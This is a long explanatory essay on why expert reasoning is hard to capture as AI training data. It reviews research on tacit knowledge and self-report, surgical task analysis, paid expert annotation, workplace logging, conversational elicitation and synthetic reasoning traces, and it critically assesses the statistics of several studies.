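The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that a person can use but can't fully put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking without realising it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many experiments that suggest this. In one, people wrote essays arguing against their own opinions and then moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. In another, people agreed to take a second series of electric shocks.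 Those given only a trivial reason to agree reacted less and learned faster than those given a good reason, but they didn't report significantly less pain.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour by picking a cause that seems plausible, not by remembering what went on in their minds. Their explanations are right when the real cause also seems plausible. An expert who explains a decision afterwards could therefore give a sensible reason that played no part in it. A model that imitated such explanations might learn how to justify decisions rather than how to make them.

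Most of these experiments concerned attitudes and feelings, and the experimenters had arranged influences that nobody would expect. An engineer tracing a fault is probably more aware of her reasoning than the participants were of theirs. But Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, found a similar problem in professional work. He compared psychology researchers' explanations with what they did while designing a simulated experiment and analysing its data. The explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccuracies were more common when the work involved more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem.

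Experts can also misjudge what other people need to hear. Nathan and Petrosino tested this "expert blind spot" in 2003 by asking trainee teachers which algebra problems students would find hard. Trainees who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, although students often find the word problems easier. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) uses the same term for experts' tendency to skip steps that have become automatic. That extension is reasonable, but the 2003 study didn't test whether experts skip steps.

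### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Researchers in surgical education have counted the steps that experts leave out when they teach. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who were only watching. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Later, a researcher went through the videos and questioned each surgeon about the decisions involved, using a kind of structured interview called cognitive task analysis.

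Sullivan and colleagues used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. They then checked how much of the list each surgeon had covered while teaching.

| Surgeon | Said what to do (% of steps) | Said how to do it (% of steps) | Described the decision (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 50 | 43 |
| B | 46 | 30 | 25 |
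| C | 50 | 26 | 38 |

Sullivan and colleagues think that years of practice had made the missing decisions automatic, so the surgeons had "literally lost access" to them. But the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who evidently could describe these decisions when asked the right questions. The study is therefore better evidence that experts don't volunteer what they know than that they can't describe it.

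Some omissions may also have ordinary explanations. The list begins with obtaining consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might do before filming starts or consider too obvious to mention. A surgeon whose patient has no obstruction has little reason to explain how to recognise one. One analyst conducted the interviews, and all the surgeons worked at the same institution, so another team might have produced a different list.

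*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) better shows how much prompting can recover. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The researchers interviewed them and three other surgeons, and compiled a list of 46 items. While teaching, the first three left out an average of 71 per cent of the items of medical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the actions.

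In the interviews, the surgeons described on average 20 of the 46 items without prompting and 31 with it. Some of the remaining 15 may be things that one surgeon does and another doesn't, but the result suggests that a single expert's account will be incomplete even after a careful interview.

For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one went through a structured interview. The four who relied on memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. The instruments helped the second group give a fuller account of the steps. The interview produced the most complete description, but only one surgeon was interviewed,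 so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's ability to explain.

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state as a general rule that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the figure for medical experts. The figure fits the surgical studies reasonably well, but researchers who favour structured interviews ran those studies, and each involved only three or four teachers or unaided speakers. The studies also concern procedures with an agreed sequence of steps. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for choosing a research question, so the omission rate there is unknown.

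### What thinking aloud can capture

A think-aloud record is a transcript of a person saying what they are thinking while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had been too quick to dismiss such records. In their account, a person thinking aloud reports what is in short-term memory, which is whatever has their attention at that moment. Images have to be translated into words, but this needn't change how the person solves the problem. Answers are less reliable when the instructions ask for more than a report of current thoughts.

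| Instruction | What the speaker has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Say what you are thinking as you work" | Put current thoughts into words | Misses anything outside attention |
| "What were you thinking on that problem?" | Remember one episode | Details fade quickly |
| "How do you usually solve these?" | Generalise from many episodes | Memory is selective |
| "Why did you do that?" | Identify a cause | The speaker may have to guess |

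Ericsson and Simon also replied this way to Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that the people in those experiments gave wrong answers because they were asked about influences they had never attended to and had to infer. The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both give reasons to distrust an expert's answer to "Why did you do that?", but Ericsson and Simon defend the reports people give of their thoughts while doing a task.

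A meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) supports part of this. It combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, between people who spoke while working and people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did. Asking them to explain their thoughts improved their performance, so it changed the process the researchers wanted to observe. The results don't show that a think-aloud transcript captures all of a person's thinking.

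Ericsson and Simon suggest how to judge whether a person remembers the thinking she reports. If she merely agrees that she used subgoals to solve a problem, a researcher learns little from her answer, because she could have agreed without remembering anything. If she immediately names particular subgoals, and they fit the problem and the other evidence of how she solved it, she probably did remember them.

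Thinking aloud works least well for the tasks experts do best. Ericsson and Simon note that thinking becomes automatic with repetition, leaving few or no intermediate thoughts to report. The colonoscopy teachers left out most of the decisions even when told to think aloud. An expert's think-aloud record should therefore be more informative on a problem she finds hard than on one she has solved hundreds of times. But a novice may need to learn the routine judgements that the expert no longer notices.

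### A short proof and the search behind it

Even when experts remember how they found a result, they usually leave that out when they publish it. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by placing short proofs beside reconstructions of how someone could have found them.

One of their theorems concerns a quantity $x$ that becomes zero when multiplied by itself enough times. Among ordinary numbers only zero does this, but there are other examples in clock arithmetic. On a clock with eight hours, 8 counts as 0, so $2^3 = 0$. The theorem says that if $x^r = 0$, then $1 + x$ has a reciprocal, meaning some $y$ for which $(1 + x)y = 1$. A textbook could prove it in three lines:

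1. Let $y = 1 - x + x^2 - \dots + (-x)^{r-1}$.
2. Multiplying out gives $(1 + x)y = 1 - (-x)^r$.
3. Since $x^r = 0$, the product is 1.

On the eight-hour clock, with $x = 2$ and $r = 3$, the formula gives $y = 1 - 2 + 4 = 3$, and $3 \times 3 = 9$, which is 1 on this clock.

The proof is complete, but a reader can't tell from it how anyone thought of $y$. The reconstruction, with a sign corrected, goes as follows:

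1. We don't know the reciprocal, so treat it as an unknown and solve for it.
2. The only ingredients we have are 1 and $x$. Try $y = a_0 + a_1 x + \dots + a_m x^m$, where the coefficients are whole numbers.
3. Multiplying by $1 + x$ gives $a_0 + (a_1 + a_0)x + \dots + (a_m + a_{m-1})x^m + a_m x^{m+1}$.
4. To make this equal 1, set $a_0 = 1$, make each later coefficient the negative of the one before, and set $a_m = 0$.
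5. This is impossible. The coefficients alternate between 1 and −1, so the last one can't be 0.
6. We haven't yet used the assumption that $x^r = 0$. If the sum stops at $m = r - 1$, the last term is $a_m x^r$, which is zero whatever $a_m$ is. We can drop the condition that failed, and the remaining ones give $y$.

The three-line proof leaves out:

- the decision to treat the reciprocal as an unknown
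- the reason for trying powers of $x$
- the first attempt and the condition that defeated it
- the search for an unused assumption
- the reason the sum stops where it does.

Searching for an unused assumption is probably the most valuable item on this list, because it can help with many other problems, whereas the formula for $y$ solves only this one.

Still, the reconstruction isn't a record of anyone's thinking. Frieder and colleagues wrote it to be instructive, and a real search would be messier. An experienced mathematician might not search at all, because she would recognise the series $1 - x + x^2 - \dots$ as the standard expansion of $1/(1+x)$. A think-aloud record of her work might contain only the three lines.

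Failed attempts explain steps in harder proofs too. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, discusses an example that the mathematician George Pólya published in 1949. Carleman's inequality concerns a series of non-negative numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, not all zero, with a finite sum:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n)^{1/n} < e \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n$$

Pólya starts his proof by defining numbers $c_1, c_2, \dots$ so that $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n = (n+1)^n$. He imagined a reader complaining that this step "pops up from nowhere".

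It came from a natural first attempt that fails. Each term on the left is a geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. But replacing the geometric means with averages multiplies each $a_k$ by $1/k + 1/(k+1) + \dots$, which is infinite, so the bound is useless. The replacement works best when the numbers are nearly equal, and here they may be very unequal, so Pólya first multiplied them by the $c$'s to even them out. The multiplier of $a_k$ then becomes $((k+1)/k)^k$, which is always less than $e$.

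Morris calls a proof "motivated" if mathematicians can tell what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. Whether they can tell depends on their background, so no single version of a proof will be motivated for everyone.

### Why publications leave out the search

Frieder and colleagues point out that journals have traditionally required proofs to be correct but not to explain how they were discovered, and that page limits encourage mathematicians to condense them. The biologist Peter Medawar made a related complaint about experimental science in his 1963 talk *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* He was criticizing the standard format of papers, not accusing scientists of inventing results. The format makes conclusions seem to emerge from observations made with an open mind, whereas Medawar argued that scientists start with a hypothesis, which determines what they choose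 to observe.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston described the harm in publishing results without the thinking behind them. Early in his career, he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a conventional style. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. Thurston came to believe that people had wanted his way of understanding the subject more than further theorems, and he put more effort into sharing it in his later work.

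Researchers have little reason to write up their failures. Hiring committees count results, and a detailed account of a dead end takes time to write and may mostly help competitors. DeepSeek was an exception when it published its reasons for giving up on process reward models. In business, law and medicine, much of the reasoning is confidential, and a written record of doubts can become evidence in a lawsuit.

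Formal proofs don't solve the problem, even though a computer checks every step. Frieder and colleagues describe how people writing them break a theorem into pieces until automated tools can prove each one. The finished proof is certain to follow the rules, but it may look quite different from the argument a mathematician had in mind.

Published descriptions can leave out things that other experts need to repeat the work. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had already built a working laser.

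Some of what passed between them was knowledge that neither side recognised. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. Scientists who copied the layout of a working laser made the lead short without knowing that its length mattered. Nobody had deliberately hidden this detail, and the first builders might not have mentioned it even if they had been asked to write more fully.

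### What mathematical datasets leave out

Frieder and colleagues surveyed the datasets available for training and testing mathematical AI in December 2024. Nearly all paired a question with an answer or a theorem with a proof. They found no dataset that covered the following activities properly:

- looking for related results in the literature, which one dataset, GHOSTS, had begun to cover
- switching between trying to prove a statement and looking for a counterexample
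- proposing intermediate conjectures and finding analogies with other theorems
- choosing definitions that make a theory clear
- learning when a technique is likely to fail
- exchanging rough ideas in conversation.

Mathematicians do discuss these things in talks, blogs and conversations at conferences. Some of this material is in language models' pretraining data, but Frieder and colleagues say its quality is hard to assess and control.

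Some kinds of work would be fairly easy to record, because a dataset could store each step. For example, to find out how fast the solution of a differential equation can grow, a mathematician often chooses a quantity resembling energy, calculates its rate of change, finds a limit on that rate, and uses it to derive a limit on the solution's growth. However, mathematicians typically try several quantities before one works, so a dataset that stored only the successful choice would again leave out the search.

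Other work is much harder to record. Frieder and colleagues list eight linked stages in defining one kind of invariant, a quantity that helps topologists tell shapes apart. They warn that the number of examples needed to cover the combinations of choices grows exponentially with the number of stages.

They also thought fully automated AI mathematicians were unlikely without better datasets. AI systems have since succeeded in mathematics, which makes that prediction look too pessimistic, at least where a machine can check the result. Companies may have private data of this kind, though, and it may have helped.

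### Learning by working together

Before developers wanted to train models on reasoning, few people needed a complete record of how experts think. Junior colleagues could learn by watching, trying the work, and asking questions when something went wrong. *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework* explains that surgeons have traditionally learned this way, taking over parts of an operation until they can perform all of it. The expert doesn't have to describe everything in advance, because the junior colleague's mistakes show what still needs explaining.

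Watching an expert isn't enough when the important work is mental. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that the reasons behind an expert's performance may be hidden from the observer and implicit even for the expert. To coach a beginner well, the expert also needs to know what the beginner misunderstands, which may not be obvious. The expert can ask in person, but has to guess when writing for an unknown reader.

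Private notes don't supply the missing record either. Ericsson and Simon cite research showing that people who describe something for their own later use write compactly and refer to things in ways that only they understand. Making the description clear to others takes extra work. Four words in a scientist's notebook may remind her of an afternoon's reasoning, but a model trained on the notebook would have only those words to learn from.

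### The expert-system precedent

AI researchers ran into this shortage in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to tasks such as diagnosing diseases. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1977 that much of experts' knowledge stays private because they are unable, rather than unwilling, to share it. *Expert Systems Without Computers* (Doyle, 1984) quotes this passage and compares the builders' work to an apprenticeship. An expert states some rules, a computer applies them to test cases, and the expert corrects the rules when the results are wrong. They repeat this until the system is competent.

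Doyle was more optimistic than Feigenbaum about experts' ability to explain themselves. Two experts came to a 1980 workshop having thoroughly documented their own expertise without help, and several competing teams turned the documents into working prototypes within a couple of days. Doyle thought these experts were unusual mainly in their motivation, and that many others could do the same. Two people chosen for a workshop can't establish that, but they show that not every expert has this difficulty.

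Extracting most experts' knowledge takes a lot of labour. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained interviewer needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and they spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy study. In the expert-system era, developers also had to translate what specialists said into formal rules. As Zou and Xu point out, language models can learn from explanations in ordinary language, so developers can now skip that translation.

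The formal rules did help expose gaps in an expert's instructions. Doyle notes that a computer following rules literally will fail when it reaches a gap, whereas a human apprentice may fill it with common sense without noticing. Language models are more like the apprentice, because they can often supply a plausible missing step. Neither the expert nor the developer may then notice that the expert never gave her real reason.

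## How is expert process data collected, and what does it capture?

Developers collect expert process data by paying experts to write, logging people at work, interviewing them, having models infer their reasons, and reusing records made for other purposes. Logs are cheap but mostly show what people did, not why. Paid writing and interviews can capture reasons, but only the ones experts can give, and it is hard to check that those reasons actually guided their work.

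### Paying experts to write

Several companies recruit specialists and supply their work to AI developers. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Mercor's figures average about $133 per contractor per day, less than the hourly rate offered to physicists. The typical contractor therefore either works short hours or earns far less than the advertised rates.

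The data a developer gets depends on what the expert is asked to do. A lawyer who drafts a memo and includes her reasoning produces a process demonstration, though she will usually leave out the arguments she tried and dropped. If she marks the errors in a model's memo, her feedback covers only what the model attempted. If she writes a rubric, it lists what a good memo should contain but not how to find it.

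Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems that involved experts. The papers often didn't define "expert", and they mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, such as by having them label data. Díaz and Smith searched only paper titles, and their review predates much of the current market, so it may not describe what contractors do now.

Forms and word limits can remove reasoning the expert could have given. Zou and Xu describe fiction annotators who had to choose character traits from a list of 20 to 30 labels and fit outlines into 350 characters, which made them drop the causes of plot events. These examples come from interviews and practitioners' accounts, not from measurements. *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports a similar failure with the researchers' own scoring scheme, which had six main headings and up to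 two levels of subheadings. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but they couldn't assign the fault to any one item.

### Contractors who use AI

Some contractors hired to train AI have used AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

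Using a chatbot to write expert feedback defeats the purpose of hiring an expert. Suppose a developer pays a physicist to criticise a model's derivation, and she pastes the derivation into a chatbot and submits its reply. The criticism will miss whatever the chatbot misses, but the developer will record it as human judgement. If the developer later tests a model against such "expert" answers, the test will partly measure agreement with another model.

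Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. The companies have no dependable way to detect it. According to an internal document, reviewers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. A contractor who rewrites a chatbot's answer in her own words and waits before submitting it would probably pass.

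Careless or hostile work is a separate problem. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing between model responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. When a contractor submits only a choice, a reviewer has almost nothing to examine. Written reasons are easier to check for contradictions, but they take more effort, so contractors are more tempted to use a chatbot.

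### Logging people at work

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which logged employees' keystrokes and mouse activity to train its AI models. The company said its models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

Employees couldn't opt out at first. They worried that the tool would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. Toohey reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) that more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the tool by early June. Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

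*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta had paused the whole programme by 22 June, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

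Even a complete log would leave out most of the reasoning. Suppose an analyst is preparing a sales forecast, and the log shows the following:

1. She clicks on the cell for next year's growth, which contains 4%.
2. She does nothing for 40 seconds.
3. She types 3% and presses Enter.

She may have remembered that a large customer is leaving, or corrected a typing mistake. She may have spent the 40 seconds considering and rejecting 2%, or talking to a colleague. The log doesn't record her reasons, so a model that imitates it can learn how to change the cell but not when.

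This matters less for Meta's stated purpose, because using a dropdown menu mostly means clicking in the right places, and the log records the clicks. The same log can therefore be a good demonstration of how to use a spreadsheet but not of how to forecast sales. The analyst could supply some of the missing reasons if someone replayed the log to her that afternoon and asked about the pause, much as the colonoscopy researchers used video to question surgeons.

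Letting people pause the log protects them but makes the data less representative. Employees would be most likely to pause it during confidential work, such as personnel decisions and legal disputes, and this work often takes a lot of judgement.

### Two people talking

The BC Protocol, developed by Zou and Xu, has a questioner draw out an expert's reasoning in conversation. It works as follows:

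1. The developer chooses a questioner who knows enough to follow the expert but doesn't share all her assumptions. A complete outsider tends to get a beginner's lecture, while a fellow expert may not notice that she has skipped a step.
2. The two discuss one judgement at a time, aloud, because experts tend to delete their false starts when they write.
3. The questioner asks about assumptions the expert hasn't stated. If she says that a detective should find the letter in chapter three because readers will be getting impatient, the questioner might ask what would change if readers already suspected the sister.
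4. The questioner decides when to stop, because the expert would stop as soon as the answer seemed obvious to her.
5. An editor transcribes the recording, keeps the hesitations and corrections, cuts the small talk and follow-up questions, and divides the rest into one reasoning trace per judgement.

In the last step, the editor cuts the questions, so the expert seems to have thought of the alternatives herself. This may be useful for training, because the model learns to consider alternatives without prompting, but it doesn't accurately show how she reached her judgement. Zou and Xu also warn that an expert who faces too many questions begins to invent justifications. A reader of the transcript can't easily tell where the invention starts.

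They tested the method on judgements about fiction, with Zou as the questioner and Xu as the expert. The conversations produced 20 traces, and Xu also wrote 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models scored each trace from 1 to 5 without being told how it was made.

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | 0.00000002 |
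| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| States hidden assumptions | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Considers what would change the conclusion | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Information per unit of length | 3.02 | 4.07 | 0.0001 |

The large difference in the first row was almost certain to appear, because the scorers looked for hesitation and self-correction, which people seldom put in writing and which the editor had deliberately kept in the transcripts. The method was meant to recover steps and assumptions that experts skip, but the differences on both were small enough that they could be due to chance. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions for assumptions were flawed, and that a questioner with more training would do better. Both are possible, but there is no evidence for either yet.

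The comparison also can't separate the effect of the questioner from the effect of speaking, because Xu talked with a questioner in one condition and wrote alone in the other. Zou and Xu say that an expert talking alone into a recorder keeps more false starts than one who writes. Testing that condition would have shown what the questioner adds. Xu also co-wrote the paper and so knew what result the method was meant to produce.

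More encouragingly, the 20 conversation traces took about three hours, or nine minutes each, including editing. The interviews with surgeons took far longer, but those interviewers had the harder job of compiling complete lists of steps and decisions.

### Training a model on a hundred traces

*Creative Quality Alignment* tested whether such traces improve a model. Zou and Xu trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 100 of them, which took less than six minutes on one processor. They then gave it 20 pairs of options for what should happen in a story. For each option they calculated $I$, a measure of how strongly the story's requirements favour it, and subtracted the bad option's score from the good one's:

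$$\Delta I = I_{\text{good}} - I_{\text{bad}}$$

The average $\Delta I$ rose from 14.4 before training to 23.9 after it. The change on 20 pairs of factual questions was not significant, so the training didn't simply make the model more confident about everything.

The evidence for the improvement is weak. The reported p-value of 0.041 comes from a test for improvement only, and a test for change in either direction would give about 0.08. Zou and Xu also evaluated seven saved versions of the model and chose the one with the best statistics. If the seven results were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.041 or lower by chance about a quarter of the time. The seven versions came from a single training run, so their results are far from independent, and the true probability is between 4 and 25 per cent.

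After training, the model did worse on another test, which measured the probability it gave to the real continuations of 20 published literary passages. The probability per token fell by roughly half. The researchers explain that training on a narrow set of texts concentrates the model's predictions on the style of those texts, which is plausible. But they also argue that judging good fiction and writing it are the same ability in a language model, so this result should count as evidence against an improvement in either.

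The study compares the trained model only with the untrained one. Traces that Xu wrote alone, traces from another model, or 100 ordinary essays about fiction might have had the same effect. Together, the two studies show that a pair of people can produce usable traces quickly, but not that conversation produces better training data than writing.

### Letting a model infer the reasons

A developer can also skip the expert's explanation and have a model work out a method from her decisions. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school. They used an existing set of conversations that each end with a pupil's mistake. Each conversation comes with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

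The experts' own account came from a framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. In this framework, the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses one of about ten strategies, and decides what the strategy is for. The model's account came from GPT-4o, which read 320 of the conversations and wrote out the experts' method in eight steps. One step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement.

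The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five pupils. Each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the expert's score for the same pupil.

| Guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
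| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' framework | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, in any format | −0.09 |

With the best guidance, the novices scored about the same as the experts. That guidance raised scores by 0.52 points over the experts' framework, but mainly because the replies scored 0.82 points higher for caring. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. About 60 per cent of the replies in the best group began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". Novices can easily follow an instruction to praise effort, and a scorer looking for a caring tone will reward it.

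Two checks reduce the concern about using GPT-4o as the scorer. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring and moderately on usefulness. A model from a second company gave similar results.

The title claims more than the results show, though. The experts' framework is a menu of options, while the model wrote direct instructions, so the experiment partly compares two formats. Format doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o also wrote direct instructions without seeing any conversations, and these did no better than the framework. But in a separate test in which GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from a college's web page for tutors scored about as well overall as the guidance inferred from experts. The inferred guidance led to more useful replies, while the tips led to replies that were at least as caring.

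### Does a useful account have to be true?

Cho and colleagues didn't ask the expert tutors whether they had followed the eight steps. The steps fit the tutors' replies, but many other accounts would too. Whether the tutors followed the steps hardly matters for a novice answering similar pupils an hour later, because a rule that leads to good replies is useful even if no expert ever thought of it.

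An expert's real reason for an action matters more when the situation changes. Suppose a tutor praises pupils' effort because she can tell that they are close to giving up. A model that reads only her replies may infer that she always praises effort. A novice who follows that rule will also praise a pupil who is guessing at random, and the pupil may learn that guessing is fine. A novice who knew the tutor's real reason would know when to stop praising effort.

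The reasons also need to be true if someone will use them to decide whether to trust a conclusion. If a model infers a sensible justification for a doctor's prescription, the prescription will look well considered even if the doctor chose it out of habit. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their own behaviour in the same way, by inferring a plausible reason. A model's account is therefore no more trustworthy than the expert's own, unless somebody tests it by using it to predict what she will do in new cases where the two accounts disagree.

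### Records people made for other reasons

People also leave traces of their work without meaning to create training data. Cho and colleagues suggest that organisations could use their customer support chats and records of client meetings. Software companies keep version histories, which store every saved change to a program, and records of code reviews, in which colleagues question a change before accepting it.

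A version history has much the same limits as a keystroke log. It might show that a programmer replaced one search method with another, but not why. The code review may contain the reason, if a colleague asked why the old method wasn't good enough. In this respect a code review resembles the BC Protocol, with a questioner who needs to know the answer. But neither record would include any attempts the programmer discarded before sharing the code.

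Open collaborations can preserve more of the search. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started what became the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to use the comments to look for a new proof of a known theorem. He encouraged people to post ideas before they had worked them out, so the discussion includes suggestions that failed and other people's reasons for abandoning them. Few experts work this way, and most of those who do are in fields such as mathematics and software, where outsiders can take part without access to patients or clients.

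Nobody wrote these records for a data company, so the writers couldn't earn money from one by faking them. They had other motives, such as persuading a colleague or looking competent in public. They also didn't agree to let their records be used to train a model, and a support chat includes the customer's information too. Pretraining data probably already includes many of the public records, so the largest untapped collections are likely private.

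| Route | Cost | Depth | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writing | High, up to $400 an hour for attorneys | Reasons the expert can state, usually without false starts | Contractors may use AI or justify a choice afterwards | Good if the expert avoids real clients' cases |
| Logging | Low once the software is running | Actions, with almost no reasons | Hard to fake, though people may behave differently when watched | Poor, since logs can contain passwords and private messages |
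| Expert and questioner | Two people's time, about nine minutes per trace in one test | Reasons, doubts and some alternatives, depending on the questioner | The expert may invent reasons under pressure | Good, because both people know they are being recorded |
| Inference by a model | Low if records of decisions exist | Patterns in what experts do | The reasons are guesses | Depends on the records |
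| Existing records | Low to collect, higher to clean | Reasons that colleagues or clients asked for | No payment to fake them, but writers may want to impress | Poor for private records, whose writers didn't agree to this use |

### A proposal to pay for moral reasoning

Developers mostly buy expertise in professional work, but they could collect reasoning about ethics in the same ways. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, November 2026) proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moralists from many traditions to write detailed reasoning about hard questions. Some would also hold long, free-form conversations in which people with different ethical views play the AI assistant. The post suggests collecting at least two gigabytes of text and keeping some of it for testing. Its main argument is that companies already pay professionals to show models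 how to use PowerPoint, so they can afford to do the same for moral judgement.

The cost seems manageable. Two gigabytes is about 330 million English words. If a scholar writes 500 words an hour for $100, the text would cost about $67 million, which is what Mercor pays contractors in 17 days. Finding the writers would be harder, because the work would take about 330 people a full year. The post includes conversations partly because they would be faster.

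The post is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. Scholars would probably leave their false starts out of their essays, as other experts do, and a company would find it even harder to tell whether a moral argument was the writer's real reason or a defence of a view she already held. Scholars from different traditions would also reach conflicting conclusions. The post treats that variety as an advantage because it would show the range of human moral reasoning, but the company would still have to decide what its model should do when the scholars disagree.

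## Why is machine-written process data often shallow?

Models can write reasoning traces much faster than experts can, but these traces often give the steps to an answer and leave out the decisions a person makes while looking for one. Developers usually select traces by their final answers, and sometimes give a model the answer before it writes the trace. Training on such traces can still raise test scores sharply, so whether the shallowness matters depends on what the data are for.

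### How models write training data

Synthetic process data are reasoning traces that a model writes and a developer uses for training. The simplest way to get them is distillation, which trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained students on traces from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. They kept the QwQ traces whose answers matched the answer key or whose code ran correctly.

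A model can also learn from its own traces. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced a method with five steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. Keep the traces that reach the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. Keep the new trace if it ends in that answer.
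4. Delete the mark, so that the model seems to have reasoned without help.
5. Train the original model on everything kept, and repeat with the trained model.

Step 1 draws a trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, and step 3 draws one from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the known answer. Step 3 lets the model learn from questions it can't yet answer. The table shows results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

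| Training data | Commonsense questions (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Traces that reached the right answer | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| The same, plus traces written with the answer in view | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On the commonsense questions, the full method nearly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and had trained on answers alone.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, started from finished texts instead of questions. They treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer process of thought and try to recover what the writer left out. They split documents into passages and had GPT-4o-mini write, for each passage, the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to it. If $X$ is the passage and $Z$ is the thought behind it, the model learns

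$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\, p(X \mid Z)$$

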